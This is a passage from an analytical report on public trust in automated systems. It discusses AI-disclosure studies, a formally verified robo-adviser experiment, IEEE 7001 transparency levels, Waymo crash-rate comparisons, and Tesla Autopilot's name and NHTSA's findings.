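These results concern trust in the person or firm that used AI. Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), attributes the drop to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that people see the conduct as less proper. In their example, a manager says she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues may find this unusual, think she is avoiding work, and doubt that the choice reflects her own judgement.

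Schilke and Reimann first found these concerns in people's written answers to interview questions. They then ran an experiment with a written scenario, in which disclosure lowered ratings of how typical the conduct was, how committed the person was and how authentic her work was. These lower ratings accounted for the loss of trust. A further experiment had the same result.

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins provide independent evidence from a study whose plans they registered in advance. They showed 547 people a written message and found what they call an "AI penalty" for messages that AI had written or helped to write.

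The loss of trust may depend on how AI use is disclosed. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and found that not every disclosure lowered trust. Readers can want to know about AI use even if knowing makes them trust the article less. About two-thirds of participants preferred a detailed disclosure, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option to see more.

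Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI. Concealment is therefore risky, but it can still be tempting. Suppose that students' trust in a professor falls by 16 points if she discloses her use of AI and by 24 if someone else exposes it (the 24 is invented). If the probability of exposure is *p*, concealment lowers trust by 24*p* points on average. A professor who cares only about her students' trust would then stay silent if she thought *p* was below two-thirds, because the average loss would be less than 16 points. The calculation leaves out the students' need for this information when they decide how far to trust their grades.

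### A robo-adviser with a mathematical proof

A developer can also disclose how it checked a system. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) studied whether this information affects trust in a robo-adviser, a program that invests people's money.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a particular property. Ordinary testing covers a limited number of cases, while a proof covers every possible input. For a robo-adviser, the property might be:

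∀*x*: RiskAverse(*x*) → LowRisk(*f*(*x*))

Here *x* is the information a customer enters and *f*(*x*) is the portfolio the adviser recommends. The property is that every customer who wants to avoid risk gets a low-risk portfolio. A program called a solver searches for an exception, such as a cautious customer with unusual preferences who would get a risky portfolio. If the solver proves that there are no exceptions, the property holds for all customers.

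The researchers recruited 520 people through an online platform in Germany and asked them to imagine that they had inherited €100,000. Participants could give any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. One group had a robo-adviser called FinBot, with no information about how it had been checked. A second group had a FinBot whose processes the testing organisation TÜV had certified, and a third had one that had been mathematically proven to work correctly. The remaining participants had a certified human adviser. After deciding how much to invest, participants rated their trust in the adviser and how well they understood it, both from 1 to 5.

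| Adviser | Participants | Trust | Felt understanding | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 129 | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 130 | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, verified | 133 | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 128 | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The proof did not raise trust. The three versions of FinBot had similar trust scores, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.52).

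The differences in investment were not significant either (p = 0.54), although the study's title suggests that verification may be decisive for investment. The median was €15,000 higher for the verified FinBot than for the other two, but many participants chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices can shift the median a long way. The averages for the verified FinBot and the one with no information differ by only about €4,300, and the amounts varied so much that chance alone would often produce a gap of about that size. Tausch and colleagues suggest that the label may have influenced behaviour unconsciously, but the study does not show that it influenced behaviour at all.

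Participants may have ignored the label because they didn't know what formal verification was, and the study explained it only briefly. The description also included a warning that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes, which may have made the label less reassuring. Because the money was imaginary, participants had little reason to read the details closely.

They may also have been right not to invest more. How much a proof should raise trust depends on which property it covers, and a proof that FinBot respects a customer's attitude to risk doesn't show that it will make her money.

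A single investment result, which depended partly on luck, changed trust far more than a proof did. The researchers told half the participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. In both cases, they named market conditions as one of the reasons. Participants who heard about the gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7, compared with 3.42 for those who heard about the loss. Their trust was higher by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large difference.

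### Measuring transparency with IEEE 7001-2021

All these studies measure how people respond to information. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, has tried to define how transparent the system itself is. It published its standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022, and anyone can read it for free (IEEE, 2022).

The standard is based on the idea that people should always be able to find out why an autonomous system did what it did. Alan Winfield, a robotics professor who worked on it, made this case in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017). He argued that an elderly person doesn't need to understand her care robot as thoroughly as the engineer who repairs it, so the standard would have to set different levels of transparency for different people.

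*IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper by members of the group that drafted the standard, describes how the draft scores systems for transparency. Information counts as transparency only if it is honest, bears on the causes of what the system did, and comes in a form the recipient can understand. A system gets a separate score, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for each of five groups of recipients: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. An assessor awards a level after checking that the system has the feature the level requires.

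Suppose a care robot brings a woman her medicine every evening. One evening it stops in the hallway. She gets up to fetch the medicine herself, falls and breaks her hip. The table applies the draft's levels for users and accident investigators to this case.

| Level | What the woman gets | What the investigator gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains when the robot stops | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
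| 2 | An interactive version of the manual, in which she can try out situations | A log, with times, of sensor readings, her commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?", such as "Something was blocking the hallway" | The same log in a standard format, with decisions such as "cancel delivery" |
| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if I fell?" | The reasons for those decisions, such as "obstacle present for 60 seconds" |
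| 5 | The draft does not define this level | Software that helps the investigator visualise the log |

The investigator's levels build on one another, so a robot at level 4 also meets the requirements of levels 1 to 3. The user's levels are not cumulative, so a manufacturer could offer the interactive guide without the printed manual.

The woman and the investigator can reach different conclusions from the same event. The robot's answer gives her a plausible reason for the stop, and she may decide to keep the hallway clear. The investigator can compare the recording with the sensor readings. If the recording shows an empty hallway but the sensor reported an object, the robot had a fault, perhaps because sunlight on a polished floor caused a false reading. The robot's explanation would then be accurate about what it had detected but wrong about the hallway.

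### When a high score still leaves people in the dark

The draft standard scores each group separately, so a care robot could reach level 5 for investigators and 0 for its user. If the robot stopped, the user would not know why, although an investigator could reconstruct every movement. The draft counts a system as compliant if it reaches level 1 for just one group. *IEEE P7001* warns that calling a system "compliant" without giving the individual scores would be misleading.

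A high score for users doesn't guarantee that they understand the robot either. The assessor checks that the manual exists, but the woman may never open it. A robot with a why-function meets level 3 even if she doesn't know about the function or finds its answers confusing. To find out whether the function helps her understand the robot, someone would have to ask her to predict what it will do next or explain what it has just done.

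Experts can have the same problem. A log with ten entries a second produces 864,000 a day, and each one may be accurate without showing why the robot behaved as it did. The drafting group discussed whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but can't understand the resulting behaviour. The group also disagreed about whether a system should interpret its own data. A raw log is hard to read, but a plain-language explanation can introduce errors or bias.

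Full openness can also harm the user. *IEEE P7001* gives the example of a talking teddy bear, whose explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it.

### Explanations that seem transparent but say little

An explanation can also seem clear and contain almost no information. Suppose that obstacles cause half of the care robot's stops, a low battery causes 30% and sensor faults cause 20%. If the robot responds to every stop with "I stopped to keep you safe", its user learns nothing about the cause. She should still put the chance of a fault at 20%:

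P(fault | message) = (1 × 0.2) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2) = 0.2

Each 1 is the probability that the robot gives this message after that kind of stop. The message would help her identify the cause only if it were more likely after some causes than others. But the message is prompt, polite and about the right subject, so it may satisfy her more than an accurate answer about a laser sensor.

Kizilcec's procedure message revealed that an algorithm had adjusted the grades. But it gave a disappointed learner nothing she could use to check her own grade, and the name of a statistical technique would have meant little to most people. The message may have raised trust by sounding fair and competent. Kizilcec could have tested this with a fourth message of similar length that praised the procedure without describing it. If that message had raised trust as much, the information in the original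 would have made little difference.

The robo-adviser study shows more directly how an explanation can increase people's sense of understanding. Participants with the verified FinBot agreed more strongly with statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works". They had read that someone had proved FinBot correct, but very little about how it chose investments. The researchers did not test what participants understood. Participants felt better informed without becoming more trusting.

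Real explanations can also mislead people. *IEEE P7001* cites work by Kaur and colleagues (2020) in which tools for explaining a model made people overconfident in it. Duenser and Douglas warn that a company could use explanations to steer users towards a belief or action it prefers. Users have to trust an explanation's author, because they usually can't see whether the explanation describes what happened inside the system.

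This problem has become more pressing since 2021, when the drafting group considered why-functions and what-if functions to be beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now produce a fluent answer to either question, even if the answer doesn't reflect what caused the robot's behaviour. The standard's definition excludes false or irrelevant answers, but an assessor can recognise them only by comparing the robot's answers with a log of the reasons for its decisions. The draft requires that log only at level 4 for accident investigators, so a robot could reach level 3 for its user without keeping one.

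## Quality: robotaxi crash records and public confidence

A passenger in a driverless taxi can feel how gently it brakes, but can't tell how often cars like it injure people. Measuring that requires counting crashes over millions of miles. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes enough data to do this, and both its own researchers and an independent institute have found that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. Passengers can't observe this themselves, so their trust depends on what they notice during a ride, what they hear in the news and whom they believe.

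### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
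| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

In the first row, Waymo's cars had about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, chance could easily have changed the result. If the human figure is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction (a range of values compatible with the data) is about 85% to 99%.

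Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes an earlier version of these results, for 220 million miles, as peer-reviewed. Waymo says only that it uses the same methods as in its peer-reviewed papers. The newest paper it lists, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Over those miles, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

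Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, co-wrote the paper, and the company supplied the mileage figures. Waymo was therefore assessing its own product, although other researchers can download the data and repeat the analysis.

### An independent check

Until 2025, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report even trivial contact, while American drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those that cause injuries. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for unreported crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead removed the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, and released their study before peer review.

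The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from several companies, dating from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, involved a car under manual control or were not really crashes, which left 736. For each one, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which an ordinary car doesn't have. Only 159 crashes met this standard, even with doubtful cases included, and 64 of them involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

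Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The reduction for all such crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it had only two crashes there.

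The two analyses find similar reductions in injury crashes (82% and 81%), but they use very different human benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 3.77. The gap is larger in San Francisco, where the benchmarks are 1.27 and 6.71. Waymo's benchmark is higher partly because it adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense parts of a city where its cars drive most. The studies also cover different years and areas. The choice of benchmark matters in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and the rates in the IIHS study imply 76% fewer, though both reductions are large.

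### Disputes about the benchmark

Some researchers remain unconvinced. In Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, objects that Waymo's cars have driven mostly on slow urban streets. Both analyses exclude freeways from the human figures, but that doesn't mean Waymo's cars and human drivers used the same mix of other roads. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody can calculate how much this affects the comparison without the mileage on each kind of road.

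Another objection is that driverless taxis often travel empty. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that this alone should reduce harm to occupants. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Six of those 31 caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people on board.

By a rough calculation, if the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, and Waymo's rate would be about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

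The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate below this average doesn't by itself make a driverless car safe. A sober, attentive driver in a modern car would be a harder standard. The insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, applied the modern-car part of that standard by comparing Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for recent car models. Waymo still had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury.

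Koopman and Liu also question whether miles driven with old software are good evidence about the current version. Koopman proposes that companies "reset the odometer" after a major update. This would prevent an old record from hiding a new fault, but it would discard most of the evidence each time. Average performance can stay good while performance in one kind of situation gets worse, as with the diagnostic software that improved overall but introduced new errors.

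Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because these companies don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. This covers every company that reports crashes, but it doesn't show whose cars crash less. For example, in the IIHS study, being hit from behind accounted for 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers' crashes, but it happened to Waymo cars 40% less often per mile, although the confidence interval just includes no difference.

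### Failures that a crash rate misses

Crash rates don't include serious failures that don't lead to a crash. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because they had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major intersections. Zipper also mentions cars that drove into flood water and through an active crime scene. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) adds cars that parked in bike lanes or blocked emergency vehicles.

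Waymo's cars share software, so many of them can fail in the same way at the same time. If one car ignores a school bus, others may too, whereas one human driver's mistake is little evidence of how other drivers will behave. An average crash rate does not measure this risk of shared failure.

In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The crash is one of roughly 180 injury crashes in Waymo's statistics, but it may be the most relevant one to a parent deciding whether the cars should drive near a school, because it happened near one.

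### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even Waymo's mileage says little about them. Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death and the true death rate is *r* per mile. If the risk is constant, the probability of seeing no deaths is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−*rn*)

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, the fleet has to drive far enough that this probability falls to 5%. This gives:

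*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3.0 / *r*

A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Zipper's figure for American drivers is slightly higher, at one death per 80 million miles, or 1.25 per 100 million. Showing a rate below that would take 240 million miles without a death.

Waymo's cars have driven nearly 275 million miles. In the first 127 million, they were in two fatal crashes, though Zipper reports that they were not directly responsible for either. With two deaths, the 3.0 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the distance needed for a rate of 1.09 rises to about 580 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around two billion miles.

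Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, calculated that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles give Waymo a higher death rate than average American drivers. But the true rate could be anywhere from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million.

The calculation also counts miles differently for human drivers and Waymo. If two human drivers collide and one dies, the national figure counts one death for the miles that both vehicles drove. If a Waymo car and a human driver collide and someone dies, Waymo's figure counts the death against the Waymo car's miles alone. A fairer comparison counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. On that basis, human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles on surface streets in the areas studied, compared with one per 64 million for Waymo. Waymo's rate is based on two crashes, which are too few to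 show that it is better than human drivers and don't show that it is worse.

### What a passenger can learn from her own rides

Someone who takes two five-mile rides every day for 50 years travels 182,500 miles. About 1,500 such passengers would together cover 275 million miles. No passenger could learn from her own rides whether a driverless taxi is less likely to kill her than a human driver is.

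She can't learn much about injuries either. The table uses Waymo's injury figures to show how likely she is to complete a given number of rides without a crash that injures anyone.

| Rides | Miles | No injury crash, at Waymo's rate | No injury crash, at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 99.97% | 99.8% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| Two a day for 50 years | 182,500 | 88% | 50% |

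After 100 uneventful rides, a rider may feel sure that the car is safe, but 100 rides with an average human driver would almost certainly have been uneventful too. Even if the car crashed ten times as often as human drivers, 98% of people would complete 100 rides without an injury crash. The dairy plant operators, by contrast, could see their pump fail, so their trust could follow its performance.

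### What people judge by instead

A passenger experiences hundreds of ordinary turns and stops for every serious danger, so she learns more about a robotaxi's comfort than about its safety. A smooth ride may reflect good perception and planning, or just the absence of anything difficult. Zipper suggests that people in San Francisco pay more for a Waymo than for a taxi with a driver because the ride is comfortable, private and pleasant. Their willingness to pay is evidence that they rely on the cars, but it doesn't show that they have judged the risk of a crash correctly.

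People who have never ridden in a robotaxi depend more on news. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. They warn that such crashes may not represent the wider crash record, but add that they contribute to public concern.

The news can also give the wrong impression of a trend. In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars had 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, but they drove much further, so their rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. Someone judging by the number of reports would have concluded that the cars were getting worse. Reporters also can't cover crashes that were avoided, and Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

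People may also judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same mistake. Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, an association of state road safety offices, argues in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting a deadly record from human drivers. Dent-Spargo (2018), in *Trust in Driverless Cars*, suggests that people blame a driverless crash on the whole technology but can blame an ordinary crash on one irresponsible driver.

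The crash data can't test these opinions. An experiment could describe the same crash to two groups, tell one that a person was driving and the other that a computer was, and compare how far each group's trust fell. A larger fall for the computer could be reasonable, because a fault in shared software is stronger evidence about other cars than one driver's lapse is about other drivers. According to Liu, about 95% of the situations in which driverless cars crash or hand over control are routine for people. When a car makes a mistake that no competent driver would make, people can reasonably worry about what else it can't do, but that worry is a poor guide if it outweighs millions of miles of evidence about how often such mistakes hurt someone.

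### What surveys found

In a 2018 Gallup poll, taken before Waymo had much of a record, 47% of Americans thought the safest option was to have only or mostly human-driven vehicles on the road. Waymo didn't open its driverless service to the public in Phoenix until 2020, so very few respondents could have ridden in a driverless taxi. Because their answers reflect what they expected of the technology, the poll can't show how people would judge the current crash record.

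Dent-Spargo describes a survey of 101 staff and students at an Australian university that was about to introduce driverless shuttles. Those who expected the cars to perform well were more willing to use them, and those who thought them reliable and secure trusted them more. Such a small campus sample is weak evidence about the general public.

Comparing riders with non-riders could also mislead, because people who already trust driverless taxis are more likely to try one. Riders could therefore trust them more even if riding had no effect. To isolate the effect of riding, researchers would have to measure trust before and after a first ride, preferably among people chosen at random to receive one.

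### Whether people think the car will do the right thing

Researchers examined a different basis for trust in four online studies, run in 2019 and 2020 with 3,937 American participants in total. They asked whether people attribute integrity, as well as competence, to the car itself. They measured competence with statements about the autonomous vehicle (AV) such as "The AV is a skillful vehicle" and integrity with statements such as "I would trust the AV to have good intentions".

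The first study, of 455 people, tested whether trust mattered after accounting for other attitudes. A model based on people's background, knowledge, feelings and views of the risks and benefits explained 78% of the variation in support for policies favourable to driverless cars. Adding trust to the model raised this by about three percentage points. This separate contribution is small, though trust probably overlaps with people's feelings and their view of the risks.

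The second study asked 1,691 people about the car and its manufacturer, and the third asked 853 people the same questions about aeroplanes. The table shows how many points higher willingness to travel was, on a 7-point scale, for each extra point people gave a perceived quality.

| Perceived quality | Driverless car | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Competence of the vehicle | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Integrity of the vehicle | 0.31 | 0.05 (not significant) |
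| Competence of the manufacturer | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Integrity of the manufacturer | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |

For driverless cars, the vehicle's perceived integrity mattered almost as much as its perceived competence. This supports Sheridan's expectation that people will judge machines on moral qualities. The researchers suggest that passengers can attribute integrity to an aeroplane's human pilot, whereas a driverless car has nobody at the controls.

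The wording of another integrity statement, "I would trust the AV to do the right thing", offers a less surprising explanation. Participants could easily have taken it to mean that the car would brake for a pedestrian, which is a matter of competence. It also contains the word "trust", so it is natural that people who agreed with it were more willing to ride.

In the second study, people who reported more experience with driverless cars were slightly more willing to ride in one, but the link was no longer significant once the model included the four qualities in the table. Experience may have raised people's opinion of the cars, or people who already had a good opinion may have sought out the experience.

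In the fourth study, an experiment, each of 938 participants read one of eight messages describing either the car or its manufacturer as high or low in competence and in integrity. The high-integrity messages presented the car or manufacturer as open, caring about passengers' safety and concerned with the public interest. Support for driverless cars averaged 4.02 on a scale from 1 to 6 among participants who read these messages, and 3.77 among those who read the low-integrity ones. Competence had a similar effect, and each accounted for only about 1% of the variation in support.

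The experiment shows that words alone can change people's opinion of a car, since every participant judged the same imaginary technology and nobody saw it drive. But no group read a neutral message, so the experiment can't show whether praise raised support or criticism lowered it.

### Whether better statistics raise trust

Waymo publishes its crash data partly to gain trust. The company told Axios that more high-quality data is fundamental to building public trust, and its website quotes David Zuby of IIHS, who expects its transparency to "foster public trust". Publishing the data could plausibly have this effect, since passengers can't measure the risk themselves, but neither Waymo nor IIHS presents evidence that people who see the figures trust the cars more.

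The experiment with eight messages offers only indirect support because its messages described competence in words and contained no crash statistics. The robo-adviser study gives a reason for doubt, because the mathematical proof didn't raise participants' trust. Most people can't check a crash rate themselves, just as they can't check the proof.

Experts disagree about whose safety analysis to trust. Liu told Zipper in January 2026 that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of driverless safety and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo disputed this and pointed to the files on its website. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, the journalist Timothy Lee says he can think of nothing obvious the company should add to its crash statistics. He agrees it would be better if outsiders did more of the analysis.

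The IIHS study has since answered part of Liu's objection. The researchers have no stake in Waymo, and they reached a similar result by a different method, which was possible only because Waymo had published its mileage. The data may affect public trust mainly through independent researchers, whose conclusions are more believable than the company's own. But this kind of checking is slow. The researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions, and their data ended 19 months before they published. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the federal system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring as the fleets grow.

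To test the claim directly, researchers could show one group Waymo's crash figures, a second group the same figures from IIHS, and a third group no figures. If the second group trusted the cars more than the first, the source would matter as well as the numbers. A fourth group should see an equally detailed report of a poor safety record. If their trust rose as much as that of people who saw a good record, they would be responding to the company's openness rather than the safety of its cars.

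## Credibility: the name Autopilot and what drivers believed

Waymo's crash figures can raise trust only among people who believe them. People also have to decide whether to believe a manual, an advertisement or a product's name. Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, is a well-documented case of a name that suggested more than the product could do. Autopilot could steer and keep its distance from the car ahead, but the driver had to watch the road the whole time.

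### Four kinds of credibility

Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, define credibility as believability. They argue that it is a perceived quality and does not reside in an object, a person or a piece of information, so discussing a computer's credibility means discussing someone's perception of it. Like the Yale researchers, they hold that credibility depends mainly on a source's perceived honesty and expertise.

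They also describe two errors. People make a gullibility error when they believe a product that is not credible, and an incredulity error when they reject one that might have helped them. These errors are close to overtrust and undertrust. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that credibility is only a perception, because people can be wrong to find a product credible only if something besides their perception makes it worth believing. For Autopilot, that something is whether the car can do what its name and advertising suggest.

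Tseng and Fogg distinguish four kinds of credibility by where the belief comes from. They call one of them "experienced", but Fogg's later book, *Persuasive Technology* (2003), calls it "earned". All four apply to a driver-assistance system:

- Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions. A driver may assume that computers never get tired, or that no company could sell a car that steers itself unless it was safe.
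- Reputed credibility comes from other people, such as a friend who owns the car or a magazine that has tested it.
- Surface credibility comes from a quick inspection. A large screen that shows every nearby car may give the impression that the system can see everything.
- Earned credibility comes from first-hand experience over time. A driver whose car has stayed in its lane on 200 commutes expects it to do so tomorrow.

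Earned credibility is a good guide to how well a car stays in its lane, because the driver sees it do so every day. But like a robotaxi passenger's own rides, it is not a reliable basis for judging how the car handles rare hazards. A driver who has never seen the system fail may conclude that she no longer needs to watch.

A product's name can draw on more than one kind of credibility. Tseng and Fogg discuss labels under reputed credibility, citing an experiment in which people found a technology more credible when researchers called it a "specialist" rather than a "generalist". The evacuation robot's emergency-guide sign may have worked similarly. But the name Autopilot comes from the company that sells the car, and it also relies on what people already assume about aircraft autopilots. Pilots have to supervise those too, so the name is less misleading to someone who knows this than to someone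 who imagines a plane flying itself.

### What Autopilot did and what it required

Autopilot combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control keeps to a set speed and slows for the car in front, while Autosteer detects lane markings and keeps the car between them. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the company intended the basic version of Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have no crossings or traffic lights. The driver must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, watch the road and step in when necessary.

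Engineers classify Autopilot as Level 2 on a scale that ends at Level 5, where a car drives itself in all conditions. A Level 2 system is autonomous only in the limited sense that it steers and brakes without a person directing each movement. The driver remains responsible for where the car goes. A passenger in a trustworthy robotaxi can safely read a book, but an Autopilot driver who does so has misunderstood what the system is for, however well it stays in its lane.

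### What five names suggested to drivers

In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a survey of what drivers infer from a system's name alone. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports that interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers in 2018. They asked each driver about two of five Level 2 systems, chosen at random. According to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get 'Confused' by Vehicle Automation Technology*, the drivers were told the systems' names but not who made them or what they did.

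The table shows the percentage of drivers who thought each behaviour would be safe while the system was on. The figures come from *Driving Automation Research Program*, a set of slides that Teoh (2019) presented to a working group in Maryland.

| Behaviour | Autopilot (Tesla) | ProPilot Assist (Nissan) | Super Cruise (Cadillac) | Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) | Traffic Jam Assist (Audi, Acura) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
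| Hands off the steering wheel | 48% | 33% | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Foot not near the pedals | 37% | 30% | 37% | 25% | 25% |
| Looking at scenery | 36% | 32% | 29% | 31% | 25% |
| Talking on a mobile phone | 34% | 26% | 26% | 27% | 22% |
| Texting | 16% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Watching a video | 8% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Taking a nap | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Nearly half the drivers thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot. The next highest figure was 33%, for the only other name that contains "pilot". About 800 people answered for each name, so the 95% confidence interval for this 15-point gap is roughly 10 to 20 points. The interviewers assigned the names at random, so differences between the people who heard each name are unlikely to explain the gap.

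The names were also a poor guide to how the systems differed. According to eDriving's account of the survey, Super Cruise was the only one of the five that didn't warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel. It used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. Yet only 27% thought letting go of the wheel was safe with Super Cruise, compared with 48% for Autopilot, which required hands on the wheel. People who went by the names would have been too confident in Autopilot and perhaps too cautious about Super Cruise.

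No group heard a neutral name, so the survey can't show whether "Autopilot" made people more confident or words like "assist" made them more careful. Few respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system. Tesla owners also have a manual, on-screen warnings and their own experience to correct a first impression. Lahucik (2019) reports in *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety* that the institute's president accepted that Tesla's manual clearly describes Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature". The survey is therefore strong evidence of what the name suggests to people who know nothing else about the system, but weaker evidence of what owners believe.

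### The safety regulator's findings and the recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in August 2021. It began with eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas that had Autosteer on.

By the time it closed the case in April 2024, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains that investigators excluded 489 of them because they lacked data, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They divided the other 467 into three groups:

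- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145 crashes, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111 crashes, the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road.

Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 with at least ten seconds. A car at 70 mph travels about 156 metres in five seconds. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the impact. These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for showing they were engaged, so the company's checks had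 not ensured that they were paying attention.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. This created what the agency called a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency also criticised Autopilot for resisting when a driver adjusted the wheel and then switching Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The competing systems that the agency tested paused when the driver steered and then resumed on their own.

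NHTSA found the safety defect in Autopilot's controls, and the name was a smaller part of its case. The agency wrote that "Autopilot" may lead drivers to overestimate the system and that competitors generally use more cautious words, such as "assist" or "team".

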